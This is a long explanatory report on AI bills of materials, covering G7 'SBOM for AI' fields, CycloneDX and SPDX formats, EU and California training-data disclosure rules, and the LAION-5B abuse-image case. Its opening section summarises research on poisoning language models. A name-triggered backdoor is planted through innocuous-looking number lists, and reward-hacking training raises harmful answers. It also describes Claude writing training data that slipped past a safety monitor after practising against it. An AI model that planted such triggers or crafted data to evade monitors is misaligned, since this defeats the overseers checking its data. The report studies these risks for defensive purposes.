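Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a small model to answer only in German and then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They refer to these lists as poisoned, although they contain no German. The clean lists came from the same model without the instruction, writing for users with other names or none. The researchers then trained new copies of the model on different combinations:

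| Training data | Replies in German when the user is Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same 5,000, with as many training steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | 4% at most |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

Users with other names got no German replies. Adding harmless data had made the poisoned data work.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. Every poisoned example has both the number task and the name Michael, so either could be the cue for German, and training favours the task as the cue. The clean lists have the same task with no trace of German, which leaves the name as the only difference, so the model learns to respond to the name.

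The same pattern appeared with a more worrying trait. Training on examples of a model gaming its grader, under a prompt that invited it to do so, led to harmful answers 6.7% of the time, about the same as for the untrained model. When 80% of the examples in the mixture were clean, the figure under that prompt was 15.7%.

The team used small models and LoRA adapters, so the German result may be as fragile as the wolf one. But the effect also appeared when they trained all the weights of a simple image classifier, and in a language experiment that used old-fashioned bird names and no teacher. Two datasets could each pass a check and still produce a bad model together, which is at least a serious problem for anyone who checks datasets one at a time, as a bill of materials would encourage people to do.

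Screening can also fail on a single dataset. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude write training data that passed a safety monitor but still made a small research model misaligned. However, Claude could practise against the monitor first.

Pieces of code can also be harmful in combination, such as h11 and a buggy proxy server, but an engineer can read both programs and work out what goes wrong. The only dependable way to find harmful combinations of training data is to train a model on the data and test it with the cue that triggers the harmful behavior.

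### How do you fix a model?

h11's maintainers fixed the flaw by changing some code and publishing version 0.16.0. A model has no faulty line to change, so its developer has to choose between training it further, applying unlearning, retraining it from scratch and withdrawing it.

Further training is the easiest repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that only 35 steps of training on correct health information brought a misaligned model down to 0.5% misalignment. That's encouraging, although Dubiński and colleagues give reason to doubt that a standard test would catch everything that remained. Further training also repairs only the model's behaviour, so it does nothing for an author whose book was in the training data without permission.

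Unlearning is training that aims to make a model forget specific material. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the material they were supposed to have forgotten, but 83% after they were quantised to 4 bits, which rounds the weights to make the file smaller. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid many of the changes. A customer who ran the smaller file would have had a model that still retained most of the material, even though its developer had declared it repaired.

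Retraining without the bad data is the most thorough remedy but by far the most expensive. The first Stable Diffusion models took 150,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, according to their model card, and today's largest models need far more. Everyone who had fine-tuned the old model would then have to repeat their work on the new one.

One advantage of hosted models is that the provider can replace a model for all its customers at once, as Google did when it redirected the March version of Gemini. With Log4j, thousands of organisations had to find and patch their own copies. Replacing a hosted model this way makes it hard to identify, but it can also get a repair to every app in a day, including apps whose makers don't know there was a problem.

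### The LAION-5B case

An emergency somewhat like Log4j has already happened with training data. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

Thiel searched without looking at the images. He picked out links that LAION's software had rated very likely unsafe and ran them through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images. Unlike the hashes in an SBOM, these fingerprints stay nearly the same when someone resizes a picture. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, since many links no longer worked by then. The search was possible because LAION-5B was public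 and because child-protection organisations already shared a record of known images.

Finding the affected models depended on what developers had chosen to publish. The model card for Stable Diffusion 1.5 listed the English-language part of LAION-5B as its training data. Stable Diffusion 2 also used LAION-5B, with a stricter filter, and contained a second model, OpenCLIP, trained on LAION images. Google's researchers had disclosed that their first Imagen model used LAION-400M, an older and smaller collection. Nobody had worked any of this out from the models' weights. OpenAI had said only that DALL-E 2's training images came from public and licensed sources, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they included any of the same pictures.

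Even a model card that names the dataset leaves some doubt about which images the model was trained on. Stability AI, the main company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had trained on a filtered subset, and some links would have been dead when the developers downloaded the images. Thiel thought the abuse images had probably influenced the models, but that a model could also combine what it had learned separately about children and about adult sexual content. Removing the illegal images alone would therefore not have made the models safe.

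LAION took the dataset offline within days. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed, and anyone who had the old list could delete the same entries. This patched the dataset but didn't fix models already trained on the images. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safety measures.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for another eight months, until Runway, which had published it there, removed it in late August 2024. Runway told the Associated Press that the removal was a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. By then other people had made copies, one of which is openly labelled as a mirror, and had published thousands of fine-tuned versions with new names and hashes. An app maker using one of these would have had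 to know that it came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to realise that Thiel's advice applied.

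## What would a bill of materials say about an upstream model and its data?

An app maker with a record of where its image generator came from could have acted on Thiel's advice immediately. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published "SBOM for AI", a list of what such a record should contain. It adds fields about models and datasets to the ordinary SBOM. Seven national agencies, including CISA and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, wrote the list with the European Commission.

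The list is voluntary. Its authors state that the elements "are not mandatory" and that they create no standards or legislation. They also expect it to change as AI does, according to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's announcement. The elements fall into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill itself, such as its author, date and signature |
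| System-level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including where data goes and what happens to it |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, hash, licence, training and lineage |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's name, origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system runs on |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certificates and known flaws |
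| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, uptime and similar measures |

The lists in the G7 document add up to 50 elements, and *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), a third party's machine-readable version, also has 50. Friedman and Leiserson's memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) gives the number as 48.

### The fields for user input data

Two of the system-level elements concern user input data. *System data flow* describes how data moves between the parts of a system, including the APIs of outside services. For the meeting-notes app, it would record that transcripts go to the chat model's developer. If the chat model searches the web to answer a question, it would also record the exchange with the search service.

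*System data usage* describes how the system processes that data. The G7 agencies suggest linking to technical documentation here, which may explain whether the data helps improve the model, what the API logs, and whether anyone derives metadata from users' input. These are close to the questions in the law-firm user's letter. The element doesn't specifically cover how long a company keeps transcripts or whether its staff can read them, though an app maker could include both.

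The element can be filled in with just a link to the terms. A lawyer can follow the link and read them, but a program can't compare the terms of 300 apps that way, and the linked page can change while the bill stays the same. The whole system also has only one such element, so the app maker has to describe the laptop summariser and the hosted chat model together, although they treat a transcript very differently.

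### The fields for training data and lineage

The dataset cluster is more detailed. *Dataset provenance* covers who contributed the data, how the developer collected it (by crawling the web, for instance, or under a commercial agreement), and how it was cleaned and labelled. For synthetic data, the entry should explain how it was generated. *Dataset sensitivity* records whether the data includes personal data, copyrighted material, medical or financial records, or anything related to national security. *Dataset licence* is a link to the licence terms.

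All of this describes whole datasets. For almost any large web crawl, the sensitivity entry would have to mention both personal and copyrighted data, so a novelist would learn nothing from it about her own novel. The dataset's name could be more useful to her if, like the authors who sued Nvidia, she needs to connect her book to a particular model.

LAION-5B shows how a correct entry can still mislead. LAION released its list of links and captions under a permissive Creative Commons licence, but the linked images kept their own copyright. A bill that gave only the dataset's licence would make the images look free to use. Likewise, the hash would cover the list but not the images a developer downloaded from it.

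Lineage comes under *model description*, together with the model's capabilities and limitations. The G7 agencies ask for the predecessor model, including any model used for distillation, and for known derivatives. This covers more than inherited weights, so for Olmo it could include QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which generated some of its training answers. But the field is free text and lineage is only one of several things that can go in it, so an app maker could fill it with a description of what the summariser does well and leave out lineage.

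The agencies also let an author name several producers for one model, such as the company that originally trained it and the one that fine-tuned it. CISA's general guidance allows only one producer per component.

Strangely, no element is specifically for recording which model a dataset trained. An author can mark a dataset as fine-tuning data, but the meeting-notes app has two models, and the label wouldn't show which one the data trained. The G7 agencies define the *dataset dependency relationship* element as the software used to create and maintain a dataset, plus any older dataset that it largely derives from. The third-party version defines the same element as a link between a model and the datasets it was trained or tested on, which is probably more useful but departs from the agencies' definition.

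### Why an ordinary SBOM can leave training data out

CISA and its partners published their general guidance in July 2026, two months after the G7 list. It applies to AI and to cloud software, so the meeting-notes app should still have a bill that lists h11 and its other components. But the guidance adds no fields for AI. CISA mentions that the contents of model cards and data cards might be useful and refers readers to the G7 document. CISA also doesn't specify what a bill for cloud software should add or how often a provider should send a new one. Cloud software changes so often that a new bill for every change could overwhelm both the provider and the recipient.

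The general guidance defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component needs another to operate. The app depends on h11, for example, because it needs h11 to reach its chat model. The summariser would work exactly as before if someone deleted all its training data, so the data isn't a dependency under this definition. The rule that authors may leave out files that aren't code gives them a second reason to omit it. A bill can therefore follow the general guidance and contain nothing about training data.

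The definition oddly makes a model's recorded lineage depend on how the app maker packages its fine-tuning. If the app maker ships the fine-tuning as a separate LoRA adapter, the summariser can't run without the parent model, so the parent is a dependency. If the app maker merges the adapter and the parent into a single file, that file runs alone, so the parent no longer counts as a dependency. The summariser behaves the same way and inherits the same training data in both cases.

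When a programmer pastes in code from another project, CISA's guidance lets the bill's author list that code as a dependency, as though the programmer had made a local copy of the project. An author could treat fine-tuned weights the same way, but the guidance doesn't mention them.

The G7 agencies handle this better because their definition covers both a component that another one includes and one that is "largely derived from" another. A fine-tuned summariser clearly fits the second. Distillation is harder to place, because the student model may contain none of the teacher's weights, and the agencies don't explain how much derivation counts as "largely". They apply the same test to datasets, which would connect the cleaned Re-LAION-5B to the original LAION-5B.

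### How CycloneDX records models and services

The G7 list describes what information to include but not how to write it in a file. The two bill-of-materials formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, specify that, and both had fields for AI before the G7 list came out.

The current edition of Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7, which treats a model as a component, like a library, with the type "machine-learning-model". OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) uses Alibaba's Qwen-7B as its main example. The entry gives the model's Hugging Face address followed by a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the files. Quantised versions can have separate entries, which helps when one model circulates as many files.

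CycloneDX records training data in the model card. A model card is normally a prose document about a model's purpose, training, tests and limits, but CycloneDX divides it into fields, including a list of datasets. An author can describe a dataset briefly, with a name, a link and a label such as "public" or "private", or give it a full entry of its own, with its provenance and ancestors. OWASP prefers the full entry for security and compliance.

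A field called pedigree lists the models that a model came from. CycloneDX has had this field since 2019, according to OWASP CycloneDX, because programmers also make modified copies of code. The guide recommends it for adapters and for models that have been fine-tuned, quantised, pruned or converted to another file format. It doesn't mention distillation there. In its example, the ancestor is Meta's Llama 3.2, but the entry gives no version or hash, so a reader couldn't tell exactly which Llama files the new model started from.

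The guide's examples also show that a correctly formatted record can easily be wrong. One example gives two different datasets the same name. Another reports a test score of 58.2 with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72. A program that checks only whether the right fields are in the right places would not detect either mistake. More generally, OWASP acknowledges that it modelled the card's fields on an early toolkit, now archived, and that the fields need significant improvement.

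For hosted models, the most useful part of CycloneDX is older than its AI fields. Since 2020 a bill has been able to list services as well as components. A service entry names the provider and the kinds of data involved. Each kind has a classification, such as "confidential", and a direction, which can be inbound, outbound, both or unknown. Here is a shortened CycloneDX record for the meeting-notes app:

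```
"services": [{
  "name": "chat model API",
  "provider": { "name": "the chat model's developer" },
  "data": [
    { "name": "transcripts and questions",
      "flow": "inbound",  "classification": "confidential" },
    { "name": "answers",
      "flow": "outbound", "classification": "confidential" }
  ]
}],
"components": [{
  "name": "summariser",
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
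    { "name": "the open-weight parent model",
      "type": "machine-learning-model" }
  ]},
  "modelCard": { "modelParameters": { "datasets": [
    { "name": "fine-tuning set",
      "type": "dataset", "classification": "private" }
  ]}}
}]
```

"Inbound" means into the service, so the first data entry records that transcripts leave the app. A user who read only this would learn more than they could easily find in most privacy policies. But these fields don't show whether the developer keeps the transcripts or trains on them. The app maker could link to the terms or invent a field for this, though other companies' tools couldn't interpret the new field.

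Version 2.0 might fix this. OWASP CycloneDX planned to release it in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. It adds a "data profile" that lists the kinds of personal information a product handles, the purposes and legal basis for using each kind, and the obligations that apply until someone disposes of the information. If "training a model" were one of the standard purposes, a program could search thousands of bills for it. Version 2.0 also records who made each claim, so a bill could contain a supplier's statement about data use and an auditor's disagreement with it.

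### How SPDX does it

SPDX groups its fields into profiles, each for a particular purpose, and version 3 has one for AI and one for datasets. Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped write these two profiles, describe an open process with more than 90 contributors. They checked the profiles against laws such as the EU's AI Act, applied them to six industry use cases, interviewed practitioners and tried them out in a company. The SPDX AI Working Group now maintains both profiles.

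SPDX's fields for training data overlap heavily with the G7 list. Its *Dataset* profile covers how a dataset was prepared, its characteristics and how to access it. SPDX also has a "trainedOn" relationship that connects a model to a dataset, which is the link missing from the G7 elements. Its "ancestorOf" and "descendantOf" relationships record lineage.

To conform to the profile, every dataset entry must give two licences. The declared licence is the one the dataset comes with, and the concluded licence is the one the bill's author believes applies after looking into it. For LAION-5B, the declared licence would be the Creative Commons licence on the list of links. The concluded licence might be quite different if the author also considered the pictures those links lead to.

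User input data fits less well because SPDX 3.0.1, published in December 2024, has no profile for services (SPDX, 2024). *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists a new Service profile, updates to the AI and dataset profiles, and 17 more relationship types. SPDX (2026) released a candidate version of 3.1 for testing in January and warned that some features might change before the final release.

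People who ask suppliers for "the ISO version" of SPDX may get the published 2021 standard, which predates the AI profiles. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0* (2026) is a draft that would bring in version 3.

### What the app maker could fill in

Suppose the maker of the meeting-notes app answers the law-firm user's letter with a bill of materials that uses the G7 elements. The entries below are invented, but they show roughly what the app maker could report about a large commercial chat model and a typical open-weight parent model.

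| Part of the app | Element | Entry | Who knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Name and version | The dated name that comes back with each answer | App maker, from its logs |
| Chat model | Hash | Unknown | Only the chat model's developer |
| Chat model | Data flow | Transcripts and questions go out, answers come back | App maker |
| Chat model | Data usage: training | No training on transcripts, with a link to the contract terms | The developer; the app maker repeats its terms |
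| Chat model | Data usage: logging | Kept for 30 days; staff access unknown | The developer |
| Chat model | Training data provenance | Unknown | Only the developer |
| Summariser | Hash | SHA-256 of the weights file | App maker |
| Summariser | Lineage | Fine-tuned from the parent model, with its commit hash | App maker |
| Summariser | Fine-tuning data provenance | Withheld | App maker |
| Summariser | Fine-tuning data sensitivity | Personal and confidential data | App maker |
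| Parent model | Training data provenance | "Public web data", from the model card | The parent model's developer |
| Parent model | Training data licence | Unknown | The parent model's developer, if anyone |

The app maker can complete only about half of this bill of materials from its own knowledge. It knows most about the summariser, which it made, and least about the training data of the other two models. Its entries on the use of transcripts come from a contract, so they record what the chat model's developer has promised.

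The "withheld" entry may be the most revealing one in the table. The user asked whether the app maker had fine-tuned the summariser on other customers' meetings. The app maker knows but withholds the answer, while admitting in the next row that the data was personal and confidential. A law firm might reasonably treat this bill as incomplete, as CISA's guidance allows.

"Unknown" is a much less helpful entry. The chat model's developer certainly knows what it trained on, but CISA's two labels refer to the bill's author, which here is the app maker. If the developer refuses to disclose its training data, the app maker can truthfully write "unknown". The entry for the parent model's licences is also "unknown", but possibly because nobody ever checked the licences of millions of web pages. A user can't tell whether a company is withholding the information or nobody has it.

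The upstream developer could publish its own bill. It would have to mark its training data as "withheld", and the app maker could link to that bill instead of writing "unknown". CISA allows linked bills as long as the recipient can open all of them, and CycloneDX can link a model's ancestor to that ancestor's own bill. This only works if upstream developers produce bills, and a duty on app makers alone wouldn't make them do so.

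The formats don't always preserve the distinction either. When an SPDX author has no licence to report, the standard entry is "NoAssertion", whether the author looked and couldn't tell, never looked, or chose not to say. The G7 agencies tell authors to write "unknown" when a version or hash is missing, but have no separate label for withheld information, so an author who wants to make the distinction has to take it from CISA's general guidance.

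### Is the G7 list usable as a minimum?

Friedman and Leiserson think it isn't. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs at NTIA and CISA, so he has some experience getting companies to agree on such a list. They call the G7 document a valuable contribution but have three complaints about it.

The weakest of the three arguments is that elements that "are not mandatory" can't serve as a minimum. CISA's general guidance is also voluntary, and CISA still calls it the baseline that an SBOM should meet.

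Their second and stronger complaint is that some elements are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in completely differently and both be right. For "security controls", the G7 agencies' examples run from encryption to "administrative measures". One app maker might write a single word and another might attach 20 pages, and no program could compare the two. Friedman and Leiserson think some of these elements need considerable standards work before anyone can use them consistently.

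They also object to government experts drawing up the list without the broad participation that NTIA had organised for the 2021 elements. In their view, involving a wide range of companies and users helps to ensure that a specification is practical to implement.

Their alternative is much shorter. It has 18 fields that they think companies could start using now, and five that they consider important but less mature:

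| | Usable now | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Name, version or date, location, integrity reference, sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator, documentation | Origin, lineage, country of origin, processing history |
| Models | Name, version, identifiers, integrity reference, licence, supplier, origin, lineage, documentation | Role in the system |

An integrity reference is a hash or an equivalent, since a very large or scattered dataset can be difficult to hash. The supplier is whoever the company got the dataset from, the creator is whoever put it together, and the origin is the underlying source. If a company downloaded LAION-5B from a mirror site, the supplier would be the mirror, the creator would be LAION, and the origin would be the websites that hosted the pictures.

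For training data, the short list is therefore weakest on origin, which is in the less mature group and is what rights holders such as photographers most need to know. Friedman and Leiserson accept that the biggest developers will often refuse to disclose it. They would keep the field anyway and record the gap as a "known unknown", because a visible gap in a widely used form might shift norms towards disclosure. That is a good argument, but CISA dropped the term "known unknown" because it was ambiguous. "Withheld" would put more pressure on a developer that is keeping the origin secret.

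The short list has no field for user input data. It covers datasets, including those a system consults while running, but not what users type into the system. Friedman and Leiserson designed the list for supply-chain security, and they point out that a list of components can't capture how a system behaves at a particular moment.

Even so, there is a security case for the G7's two elements on user input. If attackers broke into the chat model developer's servers, the law firm would want to know which of its apps had sent transcripts there and whether the developer still had them. This is much like searching for Log4j, except that the firm would be looking for its own data instead of a faulty library.

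*System data usage* also does fairly well on Friedman and Leiserson's three tests for any field, which are whether the data is available, useful and consistent. The app maker can often find the answer in its contract with the chat model's developer. The problem is consistency, because the G7 agencies accept just a link, but this is easier to solve here than for "security controls". One field could record whether the provider trains on user input ("yes", "no" or "depends on settings"), and another could give the number of days it keeps the input.

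A longer list takes more work to complete, and companies may respond with blanks or stock phrases. GitHub's tool doesn't even supply all seven fields in the 2021 standard for ordinary code, so 50 fields is a lot to expect of a small app maker. The shorter list, with 18 fields, is the better starting point for identifying models and datasets, but an app maker could complete all of them without telling the law firm whether anyone trains models on the firm's meetings.

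## What must model developers disclose about their data, and what do they disclose?

Several entries in the app maker's bill were "unknown" because only an upstream developer had the answer. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Neither requires them to disclose much about user input data, so people mostly have to check each company's terms to learn how it handles that data.

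### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for providers of "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly the same thing as foundation models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which has the text as of July 2026, sets out four main duties. A provider must:

- write technical documentation of the model and its training, and give it to regulators on request
- give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems
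- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

The second duty most resembles a bill of materials that suppliers pass down a chain. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, the documentation must cover the model's licence, its release date and its training data, "including the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". The maker of the meeting-notes app could therefore ask the chat model's developer for this documentation and use it to replace one of the app's "unknown" entries. It might not get much information, because the duty doesn't override trade secrets and Annex XII doesn't specify how detailed the provenance has to be. The annex doesn't cover what the developer does with the text that customers send it.

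The Act exempts developers of open-source models from the first two duties, unless the model is advanced enough to be classed as a systemic risk, but they must still publish the public summary. The app maker might therefore have a right to more documentation about the closed-weight chat model than about the summariser's open-source parent, which it has on its own servers.

Providers have to write that summary on a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). How much they must disclose depends on where the data came from:

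| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider crawled | The crawler's name, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
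| User data | Whether the provider trained on people's use of the model or of its other products |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, such as text or images. LAION-5B would almost certainly have counted as large for Stable Diffusion. The row on synthetic data covers distillation, a form of lineage that the weights don't show.

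Other parts of the template are very coarse. Providers give the size of their text data in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to name individual works. A newspaper might find its website in the list of top domains, but a novelist whose book was in an obscure private dataset wouldn't find any mention of it. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list, but this is voluntary. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, won't check whether a provider used a particular work.

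A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's separate guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The company must then publish a summary of the data it added, name the original model and link to that model's summary. This resembles the linked bills that CISA allows for ordinary software. But fine-tuning a small summariser on meeting transcripts would take a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so the app maker would have no duty under Article 53 to disclose the data it used.

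These duties have applied since August 2, 2025 to models placed on the EU market on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor. The AI Office could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Later that month, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, partly about how they train their models (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

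### What California requires

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer must post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system before offering it to Californians, even for free. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. The law covers systems released since January 2022. It has no exemption for small companies and no general exemption for open-weight models.

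A company that substantially modifies an existing system can count as a "developer", and fine-tuning qualifies if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works. The maker of the meeting-notes app would probably count, although its modification is far too small to meet the EU's threshold. It would then have to disclose where its fine-tuning data came from and whether the data included personal information. That is close to what the law-firm user asked about other customers' meetings, which the app maker answered with "withheld". However, a phrase such as "transcripts from users of our products" might satisfy the law.

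It's unclear whether the app maker must also describe the data used to train the summariser's parent model. The statute requires documentation of the data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests only the fine-tuning data. But it also requires a summary of the datasets used in the system's "development", which arguably include the parent's training data. A cautious fine-tuner could copy the EU's solution and link to the parent's summary, if there is one.

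AB 2013 sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and hadn't ruled by November 28. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the case, so a win for xAI wouldn't settle whether the law is constitutional. The disclosure duty still applies in the meantime, and xAI has posted a summary.

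### What the summaries contain

Some of the published summaries contain very little information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names no private datasets and describes them as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". The template calls for the nature of the content, such as whether it includes personal data or copyrighted works, but OpenAI's description doesn't give it. The *GPT-5.5* and *GPT-5.2* versions have the same sentence with a different model name. The entry on web crawling is more useful because it names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and website owners need that name to block it.

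OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the company's systems together. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, amounting to "trillions of tokens". It doesn't show whether any two OpenAI models were trained on different data. PYMNTS, a business news site, compared Anthropic's disclosure with another developer's and found that neither identified a specific dataset.

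The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin has done the most thorough study of the EU summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* reports only five summaries in January 2026, 39 by early August and 80 by December. The number has grown partly because companies keep releasing models. But OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none when *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* appeared on Tech Policy Press in March, and all three have now published some. The timing fits the earlier suggestion in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that companies were delaying until enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish first.

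By December AIAL had graded 64 of the summaries on transparency, meaning how clear and complete they are, and on usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
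| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative build their models from openly available data, so they lose little by publishing a detailed summary. More surprisingly, xAI did slightly better than Anthropic, even though xAI is in court arguing against this kind of disclosure.

AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the main gaps in providers' public summaries. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires the top domains. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which release, so website owners couldn't check whether a page was included. Microsoft wrote that it "may" take certain steps to filter out illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Several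 summaries were very hard to find.

AIAL wants stronger disclosure, and its grades depend on its own reading of the template, which the AI Office may interpret more leniently. But the absence of domain names from the summaries that existed in August doesn't depend on how anyone grades them. By December, AIAL also had a preliminary list of 46 models, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that it believed needed a summary but for which it could find none.

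### How complete an AIBOM can a tool generate?

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of an AIBOM a program could fill in from the public pages on Hugging Face. They started with 2.9 million models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each one. The generator reads a model's page, writes a CycloneDX file and scores it out of 100:

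| Part of the AIBOM | Points available | Average share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Basic identity and licence | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68.02% |

The average total was 54.31, after a deduction for missing important fields. No file scored above 68.7.

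Even a score of 54 overstates how much the files disclose about the models. The four required fields are the format's name and version, a serial number and the file's version. These describe the bill of materials rather than the model, and the generator fills them in automatically, so every file starts with 20 points. Most of the identity fields, such as the model's name and address, are also filled in automatically. Under the study's formula, a file with 6% of the model-card points, the lowest share in the collection, could still score 46.6.

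A file can therefore be valid, meaning a program can read it and find the expected fields, and still contain almost no useful information. For example, nearly every file in the study had a model description, but only 211 of those descriptions were more than placeholder text.

For training data, 38,542 of the files (39%) listed at least one dataset. The share was 65% among models whose page linked to a research paper and 35% among the rest. These lists may be incomplete, since someone who fine-tunes a model may include only the fine-tuning dataset and leave out nearly all the data the model learned from.

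But the generator probably missed a lot that publishers had written. All 97,940 files left the fields for intended use and training information empty. Some publishers must have described intended uses, because Hugging Face's template for model cards has a heading for them. A tool can easily pick up a dataset from a labelled field at the top of the page, but may overlook a sentence further down such as "we trained on Common Crawl". Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limits may have affected which fields appear. The 39% therefore probably understates how many publishers name a dataset. It's a better guide to how often an app maker who relied on this tool would get a dataset's name.

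### IBM's Granite models

IBM released information about its open-weight Granite 4.0 models and their datasets in JSON, a format that programs can read directly. Rakesh Jain, who manages the data platform behind Granite, says in IBM's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* that every developer writes model cards differently, so programs need special software to interpret them. IBM describes its release as a first step towards a full AIBOM, and Jain says the company already has most of the information for one.

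IBM's Granite also came first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score large developers on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed some indicators and added companies. Developers were especially secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models after release.

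IBM's case shows that a large company can disclose far more than most do. It also shows that voluntary disclosure doesn't guarantee legal compliance, because AIAL lists four Granite models as having no EU summary. IBM may have published the summaries somewhere AIAL didn't look, but a rights holder would have the same trouble finding them.

This openness may bring little commercial reward. IBM cites research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue in which closed models earned about 96% of the revenue from running AI models. Nagle thinks standardised disclosures alone probably won't persuade customers to switch, since they already pay more for closed models without knowing what is in them.

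### What developers keep and train on

The EU template has just two yes-or-no questions about user input data. A provider must say whether it trained on people's interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it used data from other products, it describes those products in general terms. The template doesn't cover how long a company keeps the data or who can read it. In AIAL's *GPT-5.5* assessment, OpenAI's answers on user data score 74 out of 100 for transparency and 50 for usefulness, slightly better than its summary as a whole.

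To learn more, users have to read the developers' own terms, which usually treat consumers and business customers very differently. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford studied the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats as well. The researchers could examine only what the companies wrote about their practices, and they found that the policies often left out essential information.

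Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* lists three kinds of user data that it trains on: chats that users submit as feedback, chats flagged for breaking its rules, and chats from users who have "opted into" training. "Opted into" overstates how actively some users chose, because when Anthropic asked existing users to decide in August 2025, the pop-up's switch was already set to allow training. PYMNTS describes the arrangement as an opt-out. Under the terms announced then, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and normally for 30 days if not.

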